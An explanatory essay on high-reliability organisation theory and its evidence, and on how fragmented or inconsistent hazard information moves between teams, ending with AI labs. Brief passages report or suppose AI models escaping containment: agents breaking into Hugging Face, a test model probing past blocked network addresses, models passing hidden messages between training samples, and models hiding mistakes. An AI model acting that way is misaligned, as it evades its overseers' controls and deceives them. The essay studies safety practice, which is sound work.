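# High-reliability organisation theory and how AI labs share hazard information

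## What does it mean for hazard information to be fragmented or inconsistent?

High-reliability organisation theory is research on organisations that run hazardous technology with far fewer serious failures than the technology's complexity would suggest. It grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. Researchers credit the record of these high-reliability organisations, or HROs, largely to how their members work together. The best-known version of the theory summarises this in five processes. Much of the research assumes that someone who notices a danger can get word to someone able to act.

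Companies that develop advanced AI also have to pass warnings between teams, because different teams train a model, test it, secure the computers and release the product. In 2026, warnings inside OpenAI did not stop its AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It helps to understand how knowledge of a danger gets lost inside an organisation before asking what HRO theory can offer these companies.

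Suppose an AI developer is about to test a new model over a weekend. The evaluation team has noticed that in three of two hundred trials, the model met a blocked network address and kept trying others. The infrastructure team knows that the test machines have had an open route to the internet since Tuesday, because an engineer is replacing a firewall. The operations team knows that nobody will be watching the machines between Friday evening and Monday. None of these facts is alarming by itself, and nobody knows all three. An engineer who did would postpone the test. The infrastructure team's records are also inconsistent with the state of the machines. Somebody closed the firewall ticket when the new firewall arrived instead of waiting until it went live, so anyone who checks only the ticket will think the route is shut when it is still open.

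A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing hazards from accidents because engineers can remove or control a hazard before an accident happens. They also object to treating risk as a property of the model alone. The hazard in the weekend test fits their view because it consists of an unwatched machine, a way out, and a model inclined to look for one.

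Hazard information is anything that people in an organisation know about a hazard, including test results, alerts, incident notes and risk assessments. It is fragmented when its parts sit with different people or in different records, so that nobody holds the whole. It is inconsistent when records or beliefs about the same hazard disagree, often because somebody updated one but not the other. Safety analysts identify hazards and their causes, then use what they find to set requirements or safeguards. They may work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it (a fault tree), or ask how each component could fail and with what effect. Either way, they need facts from people in several departments.

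The weekend test is invented, but H2tools' *Process Hazards Analysis Silos*, a short teaching case, describes a similar real pattern. Analysts at a large facility studied its hazards thoroughly, kept the studies up to date and made sure colleagues resolved their recommendations promptly. But the maintenance team never received the report, so it could not check that its inspections covered the equipment the analysts had marked as critical. The trainers did not know why the analysts had recommended certain training, and the emergency planners did not know what consequences to plan for. The case reports no accident, so it cannot show what harm the gap caused, but it does show that an organisation can analyse its hazards well and still leave most of its staff unaware of the results.

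### What engineers reported

Little research examines how such information moves between departments. In *Communication channels in safety analysis*, Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018) studied this in seven companies that make car parts, medical scanners and factory systems. They surveyed 39 people and interviewed another 21, whom they chose for their varied experience. They also read internal documents, and Wang spent three weeks observing one company's functional safety department. The abstract calls all participants experts, but the method section describes the 39 survey respondents as relatively new to safety analysis.

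The survey found nine channels, and the interviews found 28 purposes that people used them for, from deriving safety requirements to handling a customer's complaint.

| Channel | Users among the 39 | Most common frequency | Purposes served, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 39 | weekly or monthly | 20 |
| Project coordination tools | 37 | daily | 11 |
| Documents | 36 | weekly | 12 |
| Telephone | 33 | weekly | 6 |
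| Email | 32 | weekly | 7 |
| Personal discussion | 28 | weekly | 11 |
| Training | 19 | yearly | 4 |
| Private chat software | 15 | weekly | 9 |
| Boards | 6 | weekly | 3 |

People derived safety requirements, made decisions and improved the analysis process only in meetings. Most people opened the coordination tool daily but met weekly or monthly, so the tool's contents and the last meeting's decisions would probably diverge between meetings. ("Weekly" here means one to four times a week, and likewise for the other periods.) Wang and colleagues had not expected much personal discussion, given how technical and formal the work is, but it served as many purposes as the coordination tools. It is also the hardest channel to trace afterwards.

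They identified ten leading challenges from the interviews. Two are fragmented information and inconsistent information. The others are confidentiality, delays in channels that should be immediate, poor tool support, misunderstanding between developers and safety experts, barriers of language, distance and culture, unwillingness to share, unclear rules for storing and accessing files, and missing technical documentation.

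Interviewees described fairly mundane kinds of fragmentation. One said that colleagues could usually find the safety documents on the server, but that a file might be out of date or lack something critical, because authors uploaded their own files and nobody reviewed or maintained them afterwards. Another complained that chat messages were so full of personal abbreviations that they caused confusion in urgent matters. An expert thought incomplete information was often good enough, since one could solve the problem with 90% of it. This expert worried more about information that was complete but spread over several tools, such as a safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough to use. That worry seems right, because someone who opens one of the five documents that make up an argument can easily mistake it for the whole, whereas a reader may notice a gap within a single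 document.

Inconsistency arose mainly because the official requirements documents changed only on fixed dates. The engineers kept current safety requirements in Jira (a task tracker) and Doors (a requirements database), though they sometimes wrote up the results of an analysis in a word-processor file first. Between updates, an engineer working from the official document and one working from the tools could be building to different requirements, with no reason to suspect it.

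Confidentiality makes both problems worse. Safety analyses describe products in detail, so one company graded them by sensitivity and deliberately fragmented the information by letting only authorised staff read or forward the most sensitive ones. Fragmentation was a harder problem for subsidiaries that inherited a product from a parent company, because the parent sometimes kept the detailed design documents and the subsidiary's analysts had to judge new functions without seeing the parts those functions connected to. Confidentiality can also make records inconsistent. The company that graded its files set no rules for conversation, so people could settle a point aloud and leave the written version unchanged.

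Inconsistency caused by misunderstanding is harder to notice. One interviewee described safety experts who had grown up with engine control units and lacked the knowledge to follow the development of a newer kind of control unit. Wang and colleagues classify this as developers misunderstanding safety experts, though in this example the safety experts were the ones who lacked understanding. A team that misreads a requirement will probably write down its misreading, and then two records disagree even though both writers tried to be accurate.

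Some people would rather not share information at all. Engineers in the technical departments saw little use in teaching safety to purchasing or sales, and one said, "We don't see the necessity to do this." Staff on the other side did not want to spend time on knowledge they would never need again. Wang and colleagues treat this as groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way a close-knit group rushes to agreement. That may be a stretch, since the people they quote seem to be making an ordinary judgement about whether sharing is worth the time. Not sharing still leaves gaps, though, because purchasing staff deal with suppliers, and Wang and colleagues list supply problems among the situations where fragmented information causes trouble.

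These findings rest on a lopsided sample, since 51 of the 60 participants worked for one automotive group and its subsidiaries. The companies operated in Germany, Italy and China, and none came from aviation or nuclear power, where HRO researchers did much of their work. Company representatives handed out the survey, which may have affected who answered it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many interviewees raised each challenge, and they rely mostly on what people remembered and believed. Most importantly, they did not measure accidents or defects, so they have no data to support their reasonable fear that fragmented safety information may cause fatalities. They describe the study as exploratory.

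### One record, different readers

One remedy for scattered information is a single record that everyone can open. British fire services have kept such records since 2004 or 2005 for buildings with unusual dangers, such as tower blocks and chemical stores. For *Understanding what factors affect firefighter use of site-specific risk information*, Waring, Massey and Kalra (2024) interviewed 23 firefighters on Merseyside about how they use these records. Fourteen held operational ranks, which reach a fire first and fight it. The other nine held tactical ranks, which usually arrive later and take command at larger incidents.

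A crew visits a building and fills in a form, which a manager checks and approves. Any firefighter can then read the record at the station or on a terminal in the fire engine. But operational crews found that it took too long to open and understand on the way to a fire, while they were also getting dressed, finding the address and briefing one another. They preferred to rely on what they knew of the area, which no longer helped once the service moved them to another station. Tactical commanders read the same record in a command vehicle after the first rush, when they had time to think about it. Both groups complained that there was too much material, including general facts about building construction that every firefighter learns in training.

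The firefighters also explained why the records no longer matched the buildings. The software froze during site visits, so crews took notes and typed them up later at the station, and managers then had trouble opening the forms to approve them. The old version stayed in use during each delay. Crews had a monthly target, which one station manager put at around 21 records, and all sites counted equally towards it, so they had a reason to pick a simple shop over a complicated factory. One watch manager said that crews sometimes phoned an easy site and never visited it. Nobody was notified when a record changed. Another watch manager had looked up sites with no recorded risks and then found acetylene cylinders there, a serious danger in a fire.

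Several firefighters doubted that alerts would solve that last problem. One station manager thought a short email to the local station would be useful, but that sending messages more widely would make people numb to them. Waring and colleagues interviewed men from a single service, and did not watch anyone use a record at a fire or compare outcomes with and without one. Still, their interviews suggest that putting all the information in one place is not enough, because a crew commander with three minutes and a group manager planning next year's inspections need different things from the same facts.

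### Why organisations scatter what they know

Few of the people in these studies were hiding anything out of malice, which the British sociologist Barry Turner thought was typical of the run-up to disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined public inquiries into three major disasters to find out how large organisations fail to foresee them. The common causes included rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, problems that drew attention away from the real one, and repeated difficulties in handling information. He argued that these build up unnoticed during an incubation period, until some event sets off the disaster and everyone suddenly sees the pattern.

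Turner later extended the work to 84 British accident inquiry reports. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, summarises Turner's explanation of why available information went unused. Sometimes it was buried in irrelevant material, a problem familiar to the Merseyside crews. Sometimes nobody presented it until the crisis had begun. In other cases the person who received it took a passive, administrative view, or could not piece the information together. Dispersed knowledge gives a disaster time to incubate, because each person sees an oddity too small to act on while the oddities accumulate.

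Inquiries take place after disasters, when investigators know the outcome and can pick out the warnings that mattered. Many organisations presumably have knowledge just as dispersed but never suffer a disaster, and no inquiry reports on them. Turner's account therefore describes how disasters develop, but it cannot show how often dispersed knowledge leads to one.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. All seven crew members died. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan traced decisions about the boosters back to 1977, using interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She published the result as *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and condensed it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998).

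One of her explanations is structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure unintentionally keeps people from knowing what goes on elsewhere in it. People in one unit cannot see the work of another, specialists use language that outsiders cannot follow, and managers far from the work depend on summaries, which leave things out. Rules meant to spread information can also hide it, by producing more paper than anyone has time to read. NASA knew about this danger and held a formal review before every launch, in which people from outside each working group attacked its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, too many for the reviewers to examine, so they relied on briefings from the engineers who worked on each one and could challenge only what those engineers presented.

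Structural secrecy explains why outsiders did not step in. Vaughan uses the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain why the engineers themselves carried on. In this process, a group meets repeated evidence that something is wrong and gradually comes to regard it as normal. Booster damage appeared on some flights and not on others. Each time it appeared, the engineers first treated it as a raised risk, then found a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and reclassified the problem as acceptable. The next flight often came back undamaged, which seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan argues that the engineers would have had a clear signal if every flight had shown the same damage. Instead, they saw a series of separate incidents, each a little beyond what they had already accepted.

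NASA's official assessments consistently classed the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk", from the working group to the top of the agency. So consistent records can still be inaccurate, and an organisation that looked only for discrepancies between them would have found nothing to worry about.

The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the forecast of unusual cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers advised against launching, but they had divided up their charts and prepared them in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the recommendation. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites were expecting a cancellation. After the disaster, two investigators, neither of them an engineer,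 plotted temperature against booster damage for all previous flights and found a clear relationship, using data that had been available that night but that nobody had put together.

Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake but not misconduct, since the managers followed NASA's rules, and she believes such a chart would have stopped it. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on pressure at NASA and the contractor, which they say kept repeated warnings from stopping the launch. If Vaughan is right, the remedy is to assemble the evidence better, but if pressure was decisive, managers might have found a reason to discount the chart too. Vaughan accepts that there was pressure, but thinks it had shaped the engineers' own sense of what was reasonable long before that night. This makes it hard to tell from a single launch which account is right.

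### Four failures with different cures

These cases involve at least four different failures, and fixing one does little to fix the others, so it is unhelpful to call them all "poor communication", as people tend to do. The failures are easier to tell apart in the weekend test.

Hazard information is fragmented when nobody has all of it. The evaluation, infrastructure and operations teams each know something true, but no single fact would reveal the hazard, even if it were sent faster or more clearly. In a case Choo describes, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned colleagues in July 2001 that Bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools, and in August the bureau's Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom it suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Choo puts less weight on fragmentation than on the general belief among officials that any attack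 would come overseas. The two explanations are compatible, since people seldom look for evidence of something they do not expect. It helps to give someone both the job of combining the information and the access to do it. That person can record the result in a hazard log, which lists every known hazard with its owner, its status and the action taken.

Collecting records that disagree does not show which one is right. An analyst who gathered every record of the weekend test would also find the ticket marked "closed", and might conclude that there was no hazard. The organisation has to decide which record counts, make sure that changes to it reach the copies, and occasionally check it against what it describes. The watch manager, for example, learned of the acetylene cylinders by going to look.

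A message can also be complete and correct but arrive too late. Suppose the evaluation team works everything out and emails the manager at seven on Friday evening, after the manager has gone home. One engineer whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had an urgent safety complaint from a customer and needed a colleague who was offline and not answering the phone, so the engineer walked to the colleague's office. Tidier records would not prevent such delays. An organisation cannot count on the colleague being there, so it needs someone on call or a rule that the test does not start until somebody has replied.

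Finally, the message may arrive in time but the recipient may not understand what it means. The manager reads that the model retried blocked addresses in 1.5% of trials and takes it for a software fault. Something similar happened in 2003 during the last flight of the shuttle Columbia. Cameras had filmed a piece of insulating foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and engineers wanted pictures of the damage. As Choo recounts, the mission's managers refused, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels and partly because they did not believe that foam could seriously threaten the shuttle. The shuttle broke up on its return. The recipient needs to know enough about the sender's work to see what follows from the message, or the decision has to move to someone who does. Sending the warning again by another route does not supply that knowledge. Columbia's managers turned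 down three requests for pictures, made in person, by telephone and by email.

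## What does high-reliability theory claim, and how good is its evidence?

Turner and Vaughan started from disasters and worked backwards. In the mid-1980s three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the reverse. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin looked for organisations that could easily have had a disaster and had not. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the project, names three: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which belongs to the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. (The group's own article of 1987 lists the utility's power grid instead of the reactor.)

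The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations felt they faced the same challenges. After that, the researchers mostly watched people work. They saw little value in questionnaires and formal interviews, which assume the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), one detailed early account, draws on time aboard the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in all, during training and while crossing the Pacific.

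### What the Berkeley group saw at sea

Information on an aircraft carrier is fragmented. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any single person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved in flying aircraft off a ship, let alone how they fit together. Manuals covered individual tasks in detail but contained little about combining them. The Navy tried to install a computer system on the Carl Vinson that required almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, and the researchers thought collecting it was nearly impossible. Turnover was also high, with half the officers replaced each year and almost the whole crew about every forty months.

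The Navy coped by making people's knowledge overlap. Long-serving chief petty officers moved between similar ships and took their experience with them. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own. So although nobody understood the whole operation, the person at the next post usually knew enough to spot a mistake.

While an aircraft was landing, almost everyone involved also talked constantly over several channels at once. Experienced sailors did not follow every word, but they reacted almost instantly to anything that departed from the routine. Before each landing, for example, operators had to set each of the four engines that control the cables that catch the aircraft, according to its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship might listen as the settings were read back. By April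 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the Enterprise, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

That record is impressive, but nobody documented the wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, because crews did not have to report them. Such an error is a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event that shows the same hazard as a later accident. Without a count of these errors, the Navy could not tell whether its cross-checks were catching one a month or ten a day, or whether the number was rising.

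The ship often ran on orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected of the military, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish sailors who were wrong, and they often publicly praised those who were right. La Porte and Paula Consolini described the wider pattern in 1991. Decisions follow rank in routine work, but when the pace rises, whoever has the relevant skill makes them. In an emergency, people switch to roles they have rehearsed for that kind of trouble. The formal ranks remain in place throughout, which is why one senior officer compared the other arrangements to overlays.

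The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the group, and in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) tried to explain how people coordinated all this work. In what they call heedful interrelating, each person acts (contribution), understands that the system consists of many people's connected actions (representation), and fits their own action to the rest (subordination). For example, a sailor might notice a tow tractor parked a metre outside its marked space. The tractor is nowhere near the sailor's own work, but the sailor speaks up because they know that a jet's wing will swing through that spot in four minutes.

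The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review for the mining industry, repeats one of their examples. The man in charge of deck operations got up an hour early each day to think about how the crew members on duty were likely to respond to one another, which no task list would have told him.

### Five processes and what they imply for a warning

*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) moved the emphasis from how these organisations are built to what their members pay attention to. It describes five processes that together make up "collective mindfulness". *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) explains these processes to managers, using the example of a fire that went badly wrong.

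On 4 May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set out to burn about 300 acres at Cerro Grande to remove fuel that could feed a larger fire. The fire escaped the next day, and two days later high winds drove it towards Los Alamos. It burned 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and caused $1 billion in damage.

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. In the two weeks before Cerro Grande, four other planned burns nearby had escaped. On the night of the burn, the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip they were burning as a barrier, which suggested that the fire was more active than the plan assumed. Neither led to a strong response. In an organisation that took this process seriously, people would report small oddities without first having to show that they mattered, so the evaluation team in the weekend test would report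 its three strange trials out of two hundred.

Reluctance to simplify means keeping details that a summary would remove. Mike Powell, the burn boss at Cerro Grande, rated each source of difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. The correct National Park Service scale was 1, 3 and 5, but somebody had posted the wrong one on the internet, and nobody at the five federal agencies that dealt with wildland fire had noticed. Powell used the wrong scale correctly, and his total meant low to moderate complexity. On the right scale, the same judgements would have meant moderate to high complexity. The difference mattered because Powell was qualified to run a simple burn but not a highly complex one, and because a complex burn needs more people on site and on standby. People who receive only a score, without the observations behind it, cannot notice an error like this.

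Sensitivity to operations means paying attention to what is happening now rather than what the plan expected. The planners had rated the burn weeks earlier, and apparently no policy required anyone to rate it again on the day. For hazard information, the principle means checking records against what they describe, as somebody could have done with the firewall in the weekend test.

Commitment to resilience means being able to contain trouble and recover from it. At three in the morning Powell asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher could not approve the request and had to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire was out of control. So an organisation has to consider who can approve help at night, as well as who can take the call.

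Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The 1999 paper called this "underspecification of structures", meaning roughly that the organisation leaves some of its decision-making arrangements open so that the right people can take on each problem. The dispatcher's refusal is also an example of failing to defer to expertise, since the person who knew the fire had to wait for someone who did not.

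The fire makes the five processes easy to understand, but it is weak evidence for them. Weick and Sutcliffe knew how it ended when they picked out the warning signs, so their account has the same hindsight problem as Turner's inquiries. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that people tend to read new data as confirming what they expect. The Sustainable Minerals Institute points out that when the book first appeared in 2001, nobody had put the principles into practice and measured the results. It adds that Weick and Sutcliffe wanted organisations to develop all five processes together, which later users have tended to forget.

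### Three predictions

None of these works sets out a test of how warnings move between departments, but three predictions follow from what they do claim.

The idea of heedful interrelating predicts that warnings will get lost where teams lack a shared understanding of the system. People who don't know how their work connects with other people's cannot tell which of their own observations those people need. If the prediction is right, giving teams a shared understanding should get more warnings to the people who need them, even without new reporting rules. Experiments on shared mental models are relevant to this prediction.

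The theory also implies that warnings will get lost where there is only one route, because a second route lets a warning survive a broken link or an inattentive listener. Roberts reports that aircraft carriers used twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice, and that the landing crews repeated the same settings over several of them. A second route helps less if the same cause can block both.

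High-reliability theory also predicts that warnings will get lost where rank outweighs knowledge. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese training ship and sank it. According to a 2003 article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required it. The theory predicts that fewer people will stay silent, and fewer warnings will stop at a superior, where the person who knows most has the right to stop the work.

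Evidence from aircraft carriers cannot show which of these three remedies matters most, because carriers use all three at once. A landing crew shares an understanding of the task, hears about the landing over several channels and can call it off. An organisation that copied only one of these features might get most of the benefit or none.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory holds that some accidents will happen however well people behave. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two system properties on which the theory rests. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly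 coupled when its parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one soon spreads to the rest. In a system with both properties, small failures combine in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

Perrow argued that extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be extremely serious.

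This objection is awkward for anyone interested in hazard information. HRO theory is mostly about how to get what somebody in the organisation has noticed to the right person, but Perrow's worst accidents come from interactions that nobody has noticed. Faster reporting does not help until someone notices the interaction, although people who compare observations across departments may do so sooner than they would separately.

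Rochlin and colleagues in the Berkeley group accepted that Perrow's case for normal accidents looked well grounded in both experience and theory. But they argued that a few organisations seemed to do dangerous and complicated work day after day with hardly any serious failures, so they must be doing something right, and it was worth finding out what.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and collected many alarming near misses. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, admire the collection but point out that it supports either theory. Readers who agree with Perrow see evidence that the country was lucky, while those who agree with the Berkeley group see layers of defence that held every time.

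The record cannot decide between them. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without a detonation would have been 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5%. That is unlikely but possible, so a perfect record of that length is compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable. The carriers' record is much more informative about setting the landing cables, because crews did it about a million times on one ship. For rare catastrophes, near misses, if they are written down, teach an organisation more than a clean record does.

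Leveson and colleagues also criticise how both sides describe their examples. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems, yet their accident records are good. Oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although they belong to a category he rated as less prone to them. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were by how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

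The Berkeley group's examples have the opposite problem, because they may never have been the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues therefore think the good records of these systems support Perrow, who expected loosely coupled systems to be safer. Their argument is convincing for air traffic control, but it seems too neat for the flight deck, where jets, fuel and weapons share a very small space.

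### Choosing the winners

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records, and then looked for what those organisations had in common. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. This method cannot show that the practices caused the good records, since organisations with bad records might have the same practices. Roberts concedes that most HRO research still works this way.

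She also tells a story, which she calls apocryphal, about an American gun crew just before the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding horses that were no longer there. The Berkeley group knew little of the history of the organisations it studied, and Roberts suspects that some of those organisations' practices were equally obsolete. An observer who credits a good record to everything an organisation does will credit its obsolete practices too.

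The Navy's record may have other explanations. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Training and teamwork presumably helped, but carriers also acquired angled decks and better landing systems, and a study of two ships in the 1980s cannot show how much each contributed.

The best evidence in the carrier study may be a comparison the researchers had not planned. The Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues thought the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher. This is more persuasive than a list of what good organisations do, because the preparation changed while the ship and the Navy's general way of working stayed the same. However, the comparison covers only one ship, and the researchers judged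 the danger by eye.

### What counts as an HRO?

In 1990 Roberts suggested asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but had not. If the answer was in the tens of thousands, the organisation counted as an HRO. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would qualify. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant that could explode at any second would pass Roberts's test even if it exploded every day. They prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and add that landing on an aircraft carrier has a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. However, at least some early researchers did use rates. *The beginnings of HRO research* mentions collisions relative to the number of aircraft movements, and power cuts relative to hours of service.

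Rochlin later proposed six criteria, including that the organisation must stay reliable or safe to be allowed to continue, must also perform at a high level, cannot easily trade safety against capacity, and avoids learning its main task by trial and error because the first error might leave no chance for another trial. These criteria are clearer, but they mostly describe an organisation's circumstances and how it approaches them. An organisation could meet them and still have an accident, so researchers could in principle compare successful and unsuccessful HROs. Researchers who require a good record before applying the label rule out that comparison.

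The article about the Greeneville says that the submarine went from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one within hours. Perhaps the crew's behaviour did change that fast, but if an organisation loses the label as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has for years raised the problem of how to define an HRO. The Sustainable Minerals Institute quotes his description of HROs as "very elusive creatures that inhabit the realm of theory more than the real world". His later paper *Issues in safety science* includes both HRO theory and normal accident theory among the field's widely cited but problematic ideas. Some researchers now prefer the term "reliability-seeking organisations", which doesn't presume that the organisations have succeeded. *High Reliability Organisation* (2025), a working paper from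 IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, nevertheless describes growing interest in the older label among other kinds of organisation. Roberts finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing term.

### Reliable and unsafe

Leveson and colleagues object more fundamentally that HRO theory confuses reliability with safety. Engineers call a component reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software's designers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, and extra copies of either would not have prevented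 the loss.

The hazard in the weekend test also arises on a larger scale, between departments. Leveson and colleagues cite an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people who made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable did not know how their choices might combine. Each choice could be sensible given what the person making it knew.

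The accusation is somewhat unfair to the carrier study. A sailor who stops flight operations to keep people safe makes the ship less reliable at launching aircraft, and Rochlin and colleagues plainly admired that choice. Their article discusses the tension between safety and performance at some length. But the point about interactions is still correct, and it limits deference to expertise.

Leveson and colleagues use the same sailor to explain the limits of local authority. It works on the flight deck because the sailor can only decide to stop, which is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, the equivalent decision can create a new danger. Pilots who broke off a landing for good reasons have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They were experts on their own approach, but they did not know what was happening on the other runway.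 Whether local authority is safe therefore depends on what the expert knows and whether they have been told about the rest of the system.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the practices would transfer easily even if they did cause the good records. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in HROs know almost everything technical about their work, and that their technical processes are fairly stable. Neither is true of most organisations that develop new technology. Safety was also unusually easy to put first in the places they studied, because a peacetime carrier can cancel a flight without losing much. The carrier's technology, which is what Leveson and colleagues are discussing, has changed slowly. Rochlin and colleagues call the carrier the least stable of their three settings, but they mainly mean the people and conditions at sea. A new sailor can learn about an old hazard from a chief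 who has seen it before, but there may be no such chief for a hazard that appeared last month.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

Studying hospitals avoids some of these problems, because there are many hospitals and they did not all start with excellent records. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) turned the five processes into a questionnaire for nurses and used it to compare nursing units. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. This is better evidence than a list of features shared by successful organisations, since it includes units that did badly. However, well-run units may score higher and make fewer mistakes for some other reason, such as having enough staff. The study also relied on reported errors, and a unit preoccupied with failure ought to report more of its mistakes, which would tend to weaken the association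 they found.

Introducing the practices and measuring what follows would be more convincing. In 2019, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, reviewed attempts to do this. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute, the reviewers analysed twenty articles and found eight frameworks for putting HRO principles into practice and six tools for measuring progress. Common elements included developing leaders and building trust, though hospitals did both in different ways. Organisations that adopted a framework had significant reductions in serious safety events, but the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low because the hospitals had changed other things at the same time. Hospitals may also tend to start safety programmes after an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

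There is surprisingly little other evidence. The Institute describes a search of nearly 1,500 papers that found plenty about the theory, little about introducing it and even less about whether any success lasted. Another search, for practical tools and methods, found only six papers about how an organisation moves from ordinary to high reliability. It found no organisation seeking high reliability that had used the staff surveys Weick and Sutcliffe published to help managers check how mindful their organisations were.

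The hospital programmes, like the carriers, also combine many changes. If serious safety events fall after a hospital trains its leaders, encourages reporting and changes how staff work together, researchers cannot tell from the fall alone whether more warnings reached the right person, or which change helped. Trials of single remedies, such as a structured handover between shifts, come closer to showing this.

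## How does hazard information travel inside an AI lab?

A nurse going off shift hands over to another nurse who knows the work, but a tester in an AI lab reports a finding to people who have never run the test. They may then pass it on to people who have never met the tester. AI companies publish a good deal about who should receive these findings, but very little about who actually does.

### Who notices what

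Developers divide the work differently and often rename their teams, but any large developer has to cover roughly the same jobs, and each job brings people close to different hazards.

Training engineers have the first chance to see a model behave strangely, because they work with it during training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a case in which models used an internal software store to exchange requests and answers between training samples that should have been separate. Capability evaluators test what a model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so they are usually the first to learn that a new model is more dangerous than the last. Alignment researchers study what a model tends to do without being asked, such as hiding a mistake. The two groups can read the same transcript of an attempted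 break-in and identify different hazards, because evaluators look at whether the break-in worked and alignment researchers look at which instructions the model ignored.

Safeguards staff build the filters and monitors that limit misuse, and they see new ways of getting round them. Security staff protect the company's networks and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and they would be the ones to find an open route to the internet. Deployment staff decide which customers get the model and with what tools, and after a launch they hear about uses that nobody tested. Policy staff know what the company has promised governments and which events it must report. Senior leaders rarely see a hazard first, so they depend on everyone else's information, and most of it reaches them as a summary.

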